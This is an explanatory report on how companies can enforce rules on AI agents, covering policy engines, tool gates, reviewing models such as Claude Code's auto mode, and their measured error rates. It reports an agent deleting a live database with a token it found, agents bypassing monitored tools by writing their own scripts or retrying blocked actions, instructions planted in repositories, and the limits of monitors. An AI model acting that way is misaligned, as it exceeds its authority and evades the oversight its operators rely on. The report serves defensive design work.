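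They also specify that the table must record what each person has read, whichever program they used. Otherwise, someone could open one competitor's files in one program and the other's in a second. A company that tracks an agent's history separately for each run leaves a similar gap, because the agent could read about Oil Company A in one run and Oil Company B in another. This would be harmless if each run started with nothing from earlier runs, but many agents keep notes or save files between runs.

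Two people can also break the rule together without either opening a forbidden file. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company A and Bank A, and another works on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies something about Oil Company A into the bank's files, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash's policy prevents this by forbidding anyone to write to one company's dataset if they can read identifiable information in another's.

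This is a severe restriction. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that the original rule lets a user write to only one object, and only early on. He proposes a version that adds more walls as information moves. Under the original rule, an agent that reads invoices from forty vendors and updates all forty vendor records could hardly work.

### What a monitor can enforce

A rule can be clear and still be impossible to enforce by watching an agent and stopping it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies such rules. He considers a monitor that observes each step a program is about to take and halts the program if the step would break the rule. The monitor has access only to the history of the run so far, not to what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

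Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at some definite point in the run, after which nothing can put it right. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. (The term is a technical one and covers plenty of rules that have nothing to do with danger.)

"Never pay an invoice twice" is a safety property. The second payment violates it, and the monitor can halt the agent just before that payment.

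Halting an agent cannot enforce the rule "every complaint is eventually answered", because a halted agent never replies. However long a customer has waited, a running agent might still reply, so there is never a moment when the rule has definitely been broken.

Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If the company requires an answer within three days, a violation occurs when the third day ends without one. But the monitor still can't enforce the rule, because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. Schneider points out that a limit counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable. If the agent must answer within 20 steps of reading the complaint, the monitor can halt it before it exceeds the limit, which keeps the agent within the rule even though the customer still has no answer.

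Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine this in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. One of their examples is a rule that forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by observing the failure and then blocking logins. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of a request. A monitor can detect a missed deadline but cannot prevent it. In a company, a ban on refunds for a day after a customer changes their bank details is like the login rule, and a deadline for answering complaints is like the delivery rule.

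Monitoring software can do more if it can take actions itself. Basin and colleagues mention later research on monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as halt the program. Such a monitor could pass an unanswered complaint to an employee on the second day, but the employee would still have to answer the customer in time.

Schneider's result also means that a monitor can't enforce exact rules about the flow of information. Whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule instead, such as Schneider's example, which forbids a program to send any messages after it has read a file. That rule would have stopped the furniture retailer's agent from telling a supplier about a customer's surgery. It would also have stopped every other delivery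 email, because the agent has to read the customer's record to find the address.

Even an enforceable rule works only if it covers every way of doing the forbidden thing. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels" of the program. Similarly, a cap on bank transfers does not limit what an agent can spend on a company card.

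### A deleted database

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent deleted it on 24 April while working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing.

Railway, which hosted the database, gives its own account in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway access token on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion of a storage volume. The token was valid and gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API carried out the request, as it would have for an ordinary deployment script.

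So the agent had the technical permission to delete a database but not the authority, because nobody had told it to. Abdelwahab writes that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume. He also wrote that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but if the list was accurate, the agent had the rules in its instructions and nothing enforced them.

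MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway says the backups had only appeared to be unavailable. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that mentions significant data loss, which is out of date now that the data has been recovered.

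This is a clear case of damage done with valid access, but it only partly supports rules that depend on history. A single call did the damage, and ordinary access control would have prevented it if the token had been limited to the staging environment. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or to one environment within it, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made the broadest token the easiest to create. Knowledge of the task would have been essential only if the agent's job had required broad access, for instance to delete old volumes.

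The case better illustrates Schneider's warning about multiple routes. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. This protects customers regardless of why an agent deletes a volume, provided someone notices within 48 hours.

Many publicly reported incidents involve deleted data. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, describes an analysis by the security company Cyera of 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, 344 of which concerned companies. Cyera found real damage in 137 cases, 65 of them involving deleted data. (The article does not explain how the 137 relate to the 188 in its headline.) In nearly all the cases, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for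 confirmation before running dangerous commands.

These figures cannot measure how often agents split payments or assemble forbidden datasets, because such cases may never appear in a public report. A company quickly notices when its database disappears, but it may never notice five transfers that all passed their checks.

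## Which decisions can fixed rules stop before they take effect?

A fixed rule can stop an agent's action if software receives the action before it takes effect and can tell from recorded facts whether the rule allows it. An airline can enforce "never cancel a booking once the passenger has flown part of it", because the booking record lists the flights taken. It cannot enforce "make a reasonable offer to a customer whose flight was late" in the same way, because no record shows whether an offer is reasonable.

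It also matters where the company puts a rule, because each place gives the software different facts to work with.

### Where a rule can go

A company that wants a manager to approve every payment above $1,000 could put the approval into a process model, a flowchart that software executes. Someone who knows the work draws the flowchart in advance, and the agent handles only some of its boxes, such as reading the invoice. Payment comes after approval in the flowchart, so the agent cannot skip the approval. The software has to know which stage each invoice has reached, but it doesn't need information about the agent's reasoning. Forrester notes that the constraints are set at design time and stay fixed while the agent runs. An invoice that fits none of the branches therefore has to wait for a person.

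A platform can also take over the planning. For each request, the platform's own agents write a plan, check it against company policy and obtain any approvals. They then pass the approved steps to the agent the company bought. The platform needs the full request and enough information to plan the work well. Forrester objects that this removes the planning ability the company paid for and leaves "a glorified function call". In a less restrictive version, the agent writes the plan, and the platform can block it, send it for approval or narrow its scope. This works only while the agent follows its plan, and an invoice agent may need to change its plan when a purchase order doesn't match the invoice.

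A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and can withhold a tool or the credential for it. Its rules can depend on the tool, the type of agent, the user or the team. An agent without a payment credential cannot pay anyone, even if it decides to. But once the agent has the credential, these rules do not distinguish between invoices.

A policy engine can check facts outside the tool call, such as the invoice total or whether a manager has approved the payment. This makes it the most flexible of these options and probably the most work. Someone has to connect it to every tool and data source, and correct it when it blocks payments the company wanted to make.

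Finally, the payment service itself can reject any payment above $1,000 that has no approval on record. OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A limit inside the service covers every agent and every employee, including an agent that reaches the service by a route nobody expected. However, the service can check a payment only against the data it stores, which rarely includes the agent's task. The company must also be able to change the service, which may be hard if it rents the service from a vendor.

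### Rules in the prompt

Writing a rule into the agent's instructions is much easier than enforcing it with a fixed control. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository where a file tells the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The company's instructions and the planted text both reach the model as text, and the model might follow either. A repository setting that blocks such changes works whichever one the model follows.

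Instructions greatly reduce violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests agents on PolicyGym, a benchmark that includes episodes designed to provoke violations of a company policy. Agents that had not received the policy, and so could not know the rules, made forbidden calls in more than 98 per cent of these episodes. With the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 13 to 15 per cent of them, depending on the test set. Ordinary work probably produces fewer violations, but a company that relies on the prompt for its payment rules should still expect some forbidden payments to go through.

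PolicyGym belongs to a line of benchmarks that began with τ-bench in 2024. In τ-bench and its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, an agent handles customer service for a fictional company, another model plays the customer, and the company's policy is a document in the agent's prompt. Each benchmark then checks whether the final state of the database is correct. Many of the tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it.

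Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench five times each. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 29.6 per cent of attempts, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in 61.2 per cent. GPT-4o mini's estimated chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task was only 8 per cent, so a company could infer little from one success about how it would handle the same case again. Newer models have replaced both, and these figures include failures unrelated to policy, such as booking the wrong flight.

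In 78 per cent of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Some of those failures must have been ordinary mistakes, but whatever the cause, neither the agent nor anyone reviewing the run would have received a warning.

### AgenticRei, step by step

A policy engine uses fixed rules, rather than the model's judgment, to decide whether an agent may take an action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such engine, called AgenticRei. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions.) In one example, an agent makes payments for a financial company, and its policy forbids high-value payments unless the treasury has approved them.

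1. **Extract.** The agent proposes a payment. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, here the payments agent, "execute payment" and the transaction. It labels the transaction as high-value if it is one. It also discards any credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** The engine looks for rules that match. The prohibition on high-value payments matches. If the agent has presented a treasury approval, a permission matches as well, and a separate priority rule states that the permission wins. The permission carries an obligation to file a report with FinCEN, the US financial-crime authority, within 15 days. Another rule waives the report for exempt customers. The engine returns one of three verdicts: permit, prohibit, or deny by default because no rule settled the matter.
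3. **Apply.** If the verdict is to permit, the payment goes ahead and the agent receives the result together with the obligation. Otherwise the agent receives a message about the policy violation.

The engine then records which rule matched and which version of the policy was in force. An investigator could use this record to find out why a payment went through in March, even if the company changed the rules in April.

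Rules can also refer to categories. A ban on reading "protected health information" covers a genetic test result if the company lists genetic tests under that heading. If the company later adds a new type of health record to the list, the ban covers it without any change to the rule, but the ban would not stop an agent from reading a mislabelled record.

Many policy engines can only allow or deny an action, so it is useful that AgenticRei can also attach obligations, such as reporting a payment by a deadline. However, it enforces them only in part. It always issues the obligation, but relies on the agent to file the report. If the agent misses the deadline, the software alerts someone, but the payment has already gone out by then.

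The payment example also shows how much a company has to write down when the default is to deny. Its printed rules permit only payments that have treasury approval, so read literally, they would block every routine invoice. A real policy would need more permissions for ordinary work, and each one could allow too much. AgenticRei also judges one action at a time, so it would presumably miss a payment split into smaller ones unless the company supplied a running total.

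In preliminary measurements on one machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, and the policy query itself took less than 1 millisecond. But Joshi and colleagues simulated the credential checks. The prototype compares the issuer with a list of trusted issuers and does not verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged approval that names a trusted issuer might well pass. Work to connect the engine to production agent software is still under way. The policies are worked examples, and Joshi and colleagues did not measure how many violations the engine stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

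### Violations stopped and work blocked

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules. Each rule has three parts: an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. For example, one rule checks before a bank transfer whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Rules can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider.

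Reddy and colleagues added what they call gates to the airline benchmark. Each gate is a short program that receives the name of the tool, the arguments and the current database, and allows or rejects the call:

g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}

Their four gates cover cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers, and changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. *SOCpilot* (2026) applies a similar check to models' plans for responding to security incidents.

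| Agent and rules | Test | Violations | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, AgentSpec | 750 risky instructions | Rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | 58 of the 333 were harmless |
| Robot agent, AgentSpec | Ten kinds of hazard | Agent completed no hazardous tasks | Completed safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent |
| GPT-4o mini, airline gates | 50 tasks, five attempts each | Gates rejected 132 calls | Task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent |
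| GPT-5.2, airline gates | The same tasks | Gates rejected calls in 43 of 250 runs | Task success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent |
| Incident-response models, plan check | 800 runs | Violations fell to nearly zero | Task coverage held steady |

The first row totals the results for 25 risk categories and gives a detection rate of 79 per cent. Wang and colleagues claim more than 90 per cent. The difference seems to come from two categories in which the agent wrote code but left out the flaw it had been told to include, so there was nothing for a rule to detect. Without those categories, the rate is 91 per cent. The researchers both wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks and judged whether the flagged programs were harmful. A company writing rules for risks it knows less well would probably do worse.

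*SOCpilot* reports that violations fell to nearly zero. This is unsurprising, because every violation in its main test broke one of two rules about approval, and software that removes unapproved actions will almost automatically eliminate such violations. The plans still covered their tasks afterwards, which is a more informative result.

The airline study is more useful because it measures whether the agent finished the job correctly. Success went up when the gates were on. After a forbidden cancellation, the agent can no longer complete the task, so blocking the call gives it another chance. Reddy and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o mini test with new random seeds and got almost the same improvement. They did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test, where the margin of error for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

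Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. Reddy and colleagues compared rejected calls from several sets of runs with the correct solutions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were right, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong. Even a correct rejection did not always help. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection until it failed.

The cancellation gate helped most when the customer lied. In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without gates succeeded at most once in 16. The gate checks the booking record instead of relying on the customer's account. A clearer prompt would not have helped, because the model may apply the correct rule to false information.

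This evidence is limited because Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks. They also did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt, which would have taken almost no effort and might have prevented some of the other violations.

They also tested a retail company whose tools already reject forbidden requests. Gates did not improve the results there. Successes went from 40 of 64 attempts to 37, largely because a bug in a gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. This supports putting a rule inside the affected system where possible, since a second copy elsewhere adds another place for errors.

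Checking an action against fixed rules rarely takes long enough to matter. AgentSpec takes about 3 milliseconds to check a coding agent's action, in runs that last 25 seconds on average. Rejecting an action can cause a longer delay, because the agent may then make more tool calls. In *AgentLTL* (2026), blocking an action and warning the model added about 6 tool calls for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 10 for a Gemma model. Each extra call may mean another request to the model, which takes far longer than the check. For rules about the order or number of actions, the models repeated the blocked call less than 1.1 per cent of the time.

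### Engines that keep track of a run

The gates above depend mostly on the current state of the database. Other engines also track what has happened during a run. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) turns each rule into a small state machine. For example, when an agent requests a bank transfer, the machine moves from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves within 60 seconds, it moves to "accepted". Otherwise, it can report a violation. This prevents a bad transfer only if other software holds the payment during the wait.

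The system was tested on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, in which a language model wrote the record of the agent's behaviour. The reported detection rate was high, with few false alarms, but the misbehaviour in these generated records may differ a good deal from what agents do in a company.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record a run as a graph of which events may have influenced which. One of their rules reads:

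Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The engine blocks any action that sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The dependence can be indirect. If an agent reads a stranger's document and a confidential file, writes notes on both, and emails the notes outside the company, the engine blocks the email. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the material that agents read, the engine stopped attacks about as well as an established method for controlling the flow of information, and agents completed substantially more of their tasks.

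This rule is narrower than Schneider's ban on sending anything after reading a file, but it would still be too strict for the furniture retailer. If the supplier emailed to ask for the delivery address, that email would count as untrusted input. The engine would then block any reply the agent wrote after reading the customer's record, because the graph does not show which fields the agent used.

Kaptein and colleagues call Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) the most formally rigorous work on this subject. They say its method gives probabilistic guarantees that a single agent will comply.

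### Unforeseen cases and vague words

All these engines apply rules that somebody thought of, so a company that never expected its invoice agent to renew a subscription probably has no rule about renewals. Denying actions by default would stop the renewal, but it would also stop harmless actions that nobody expected. A rule that relies on a list can likewise miss items left off the list. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write AgentSpec rules to protect important system files, the rules recognised the files named in the examples but missed similar ones.

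Vague words are harder to deal with because the company did foresee the case. Suppose the policy allows a refund after an "unreasonable" delay. A programmer can turn that into "more than five days", which is easy to enforce but would wrongly deny a refund for a birthday cake that arrives a day late. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can decide from the call and the current data, and exclude rules that need legal interpretation or human judgement. In the AgentSpec tests, a model wrote a rule from the vague instruction not to pour liquids, "to prevent unsafe results". The rule banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

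A fixed rule can still handle part of a vague policy. The cake shop could approve refunds automatically after five days, reject them for deliveries that arrived on time, and send everything in between to an employee. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) gives four possible outcomes of a check: allow the action, block it, escalate it to a human, or alter it, for instance by removing sensitive text. The paper's prototype also has limits that require no judgement about content, such as 25 tool calls for one agent or a dollar of total cost. These limits don't identify bad decisions, but they can stop a run that has gone badly wrong.

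### Ways around the check

Luo and Leon-Garcia state that a checking layer is comprehensive only if all relevant access passes through it. An agent that can run code may be able to avoid it. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email, bypassing the company's monitored email tool. An agent might do this without intending to evade monitoring, for instance if the approved tool returned an error and a short script was an obvious alternative. Kaptein and colleagues add that most company agents currently cannot run code without restrictions.

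OpenAI similarly warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. The script fails if the company blocks direct connections to the mail service and keeps the credentials outside the agent's environment. This no longer holds if the agent finds a credential elsewhere, as the coding agent at PocketOS did.

A company may have nowhere to attach a policy engine to an outside vendor's agent. Forrester points out that the vendor may give the company no access to the agent's plan, its individual actions or the record of its run. Access can also be partial. Wang, Singhal and colleagues found that some agent frameworks support detailed monitoring while others mainly reveal actions.

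Even with a closed agent, the company decides which credentials to grant and what its own systems will accept. If the agent pays invoices through the company's payment service, the limit in that service still applies. If the agent works entirely inside the vendor's systems, the company must either rely on the vendor's settings or keep consequential actions away from the agent.

### When the engine fails

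The engine that checks the rules can crash, time out or lose its connection to the data it needs. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the agent's actions go ahead when this happens.

AgenticRei denies the action after any internal failure, whereas if one of the airline gates crashes, the call goes through. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that a programming error would not block legitimate work, but it weakens their claim that a gate always stops the action it covers. *MI9* also accepts missing some violations, arguing that halting legitimate work by mistake is often worse. Its system may overlook a breach if reports of an agent's actions arrive too late or out of order.

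It makes sense for a company to decide separately for each type of action whether a failed engine should block it or let it through. Most payments can wait an hour for an engineer to restart the engine. Blocking every lookup of a customer's address for that hour would halt a support desk, and the lookups do comparatively little harm. An agent that freezes stolen cards should perhaps be able to continue without the engine, because the danger there comes from delay. It also makes sense to alert someone whenever an engine fails, since a failure that lets actions through may otherwise go unnoticed for weeks.

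### Trying a rule in the log first

A company can find many bad rules before they block anything. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy rules on groups of agents, can respond to a violation by blocking the action, masking some of the data, or logging a warning and letting the action proceed. If the company starts with warnings, it gets a list of the actions the rule would have blocked, and an employee who knows the work can identify the ones that should be allowed. A few dozen entries would have been enough to reveal the problem with the airline's baggage gate.

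The company can also test a rule on old runs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compares checking calls one by one, as an engine would during a run, with checking them afterwards. The decisions were identical across 1,134 recorded runs and 2,975 tool calls, as they had to be, because the check always returns the same result for the same call and the same data. The company therefore needs the data as it stood at the time of each call. If it tests a cancellation rule on last month's runs with today's booking records, the rule will appear to block cancellations that were valid when they were made, because some passengers will have flown since then.

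A company can't tell from a log of warnings how the agent would respond to a block. The agent might correct the call, give up, or look for another route, so the company still needs to try blocking with a small share of the work or in a test system. If a rule covers a rare event, such as paying a new vendor's first invoice twice, a month without warnings is also little evidence of whether the rule is correct.

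During the trial, every real violation still takes effect. For consequential actions such as payments, the company can require an employee to approve each flagged action, which tests the rule without letting bad payments through.

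## Can a second model or a human reviewer judge an agent's decision?

When fixed rules can't settle a refund request, a cake shop can send it to an employee or a reviewing model. Either can interpret a phrase like "unreasonable delay", but may get it wrong.

A reviewer can miss a wrong action or flag a right one. A company needs to know both error rates, because a reviewer can reduce either one to zero by flagging everything or flagging nothing.

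### Plans, actions and runs

What a reviewing model can catch depends on whether it judges the agent's plan, a single action or the run as a whole.

| What it judges | What it reads | When it can intervene | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The task, company policy and the proposed steps | Before the first step | Anything the agent decides later |
| Action | The task, earlier calls and the proposed call | Before that call executes | Facts that are in neither the task nor the calls |
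| Run | The task, its scope, and the calls and results so far | During the run or afterwards | Gradual drift, and harm done before the alert |

The invoice agent that tried to renew a document-signing subscription might have planned to match the invoice to an order, check the vendor and pay. A reviewer would rightly have approved that plan. The agent decided on the renewal only after it found that the subscription was about to lapse. A model reviewing each action would receive the renewal payment together with the original task, and could notice that nobody had asked for a renewal. A model scoring the run might notice the agent straying from its task earlier, when it opened the subscription's billing page, or only after the payment.

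Forrester points out that plan review is also difficult because software must first convert the plan into a standard form, and an agent can word the same plan in many ways. Forrester also describes products that score a run for drift and can stop it midway, but gives no error rates for these or for plan-review products.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a model to judge whole runs. The judge receives the user's request and a statement of scope, and can search every tool call and result. To report a violation, it must cite a specific call and the clause that the call violated. An attempt counts even if the target system returned an error, but considering a forbidden step does not. The judge can't overturn a violation that a mechanical check has already established. A company could do the same, letting a model add to the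 violations found by fixed rules but not remove any.

Other systems learn what normal runs look like and flag runs that differ. *AgentGuardian* (2026) detected 18 of 20 policy violations in tests on two applications, but 20 cases are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. Half of its false alarms came from runs with unusually long inputs or processing times, which may be worth reviewing but aren't necessarily wrong.

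### A reviewing model in daily use

The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each command and file change by default. In auto mode, a reviewing model makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on some plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

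Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The harness allows tools that only read, along with edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control.
2. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking.
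3. If that answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

The reviewing model reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own comments so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

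This disadvantage would be greater for business decisions. A company that applied Anthropic's design to invoices would probably have to supply the purchase order from its own records.

Auto mode's instructions for judging authority would carry over more easily. Under them, the reviewing model treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies, so the reviewing model should block the deletion.

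### Measured error rates

Anthropic tested this system on real tool calls by its employees, on dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it independently on tasks that deliberately left the extent of the agent's authority unclear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two later tests, one using dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers and the other using attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research.

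| Test set | Wrong actions missed | Right actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real sessions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Commands from the human study | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |

The rates in the third row cover the 160 actions that reached the reviewing model. The system's miss rate was 81 per cent when actions that the harness allowed without review are included. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so they do not think their results contradict Anthropic's. A company whose employees give vague instructions might get results between the two.

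The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. It is still the most relevant figure because these were real cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the shared history.

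The two stages of review also show the trade-off between missing dangerous actions and blocking ordinary ones. The quick first stage missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

A reviewing model may also share the agent's blind spots. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes tests in which the same model wrote code and then, as a separate agent, judged whether the code would work. On 100 programming tasks, reviewers based on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73 per cent success rate, but only 35 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Asking reviewers to find bugs, rather than to verify that the code was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. The tests didn't include reviewers based on a different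 model, so they don't establish how much using one would help.

### When wrong actions are rare

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewing model catches 80 per cent of the wrong actions and flags 1 per cent of the right ones. It would flag about 108 actions a day, and about 100 of those would be right.

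| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Right actions | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 108 | about 9,892 | 10,000 |

About 7 per cent of the alerts concern a wrong action, so an employee who checks them will find about a dozen harmless actions for each wrong one. Two wrong actions will never reach the employee.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last two wrong actions. If the reviewing model caught all 10 wrong actions, only 10 of its 110 alerts would be genuine, or 9 per cent. With Anthropic's rates from real sessions, it would catch about 8 wrong actions and flag about 40 right ones, so roughly one alert in six would be genuine.

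False alarms also add up over a run. *AgentPolicyForge* gives the probability that a harmless run of n calls triggers at least one false alarm:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the probability of a false alarm on each call. If p is 1 per cent, a run of 50 calls has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If p is 0.4 per cent, the chance is about 18 per cent. The formula assumes independence, as does the combined policy score in Kyvvu's engine. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in unusual runs, so more of the ordinary runs would have none.

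The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alert. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the work. If every alert stopped the run until an employee responded, the same error rate could make the agent useless for long tasks. But retries also carry a risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal, and a reviewing model may miss the second attempt.

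### The agent's own explanation

A model's written reasoning is more text from the same model, and it can leave out whatever determined the action. If the invoice agent writes "the amount matches the order, so I will pay", the company has learned only that the model produced this reason. The model might have paid even if the amounts had differed.

The company can check this by rerunning the agent in a test system with a mismatched order. If the agent still pays, the stated reason did not control the decision. If it stops, the reason is more credible. It makes sense to repeat the test a few times because an agent can act differently each time.

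An agent's written reasoning is much stronger evidence when it is incriminating than when it looks harmless. If an agent writes that it will split a payment to avoid a manager's approval, someone should investigate, even if each transfer looks ordinary. Anthropic regards reading a model's reasoning and checking its actions as complementary. Reading the reasoning can reveal a bad aim behind ordinary-looking actions, and checking the actions can stop a harmful one even when the reasoning looks innocent.

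Anthropic also found that giving the reviewing model the agent's comments and tool results made it worse at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic thinks one possible cause is that the agent's account influenced the verdict. The reviewing model missed the fewest dangerous actions when the user's messages were removed as well, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports reduced monitorability, which suggests companies should not count on written reasoning becoming better evidence as models improve.

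Reports that agents write after finishing a task have the same weakness. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that acted may also produce the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its action. An employee who reads only that report can check the agent's work only against the agent's own account.

### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If 10 actions in 10,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

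Planting a request that the reviewer should refuse gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

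These testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its alternative to manual approval. But the decline over a session fits the familiar problem of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are too many. Users also avoid prompts altogether, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic.

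The same habits appear in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may show the command `python3 setup.py` without describing what the script does. Some reports evidently fall into both groups.

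Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a description of the whole job than with a single command.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. In one of the nine scenarios, a hidden note in a résumé caused a recruitment agent to favour that candidate. Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed that something was wrong. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios, perhaps because they trusted the agent's process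 and paid less attention to its content. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted the participant and made the problem easy to verify.

Checking more does not always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their success at finding defects varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed.

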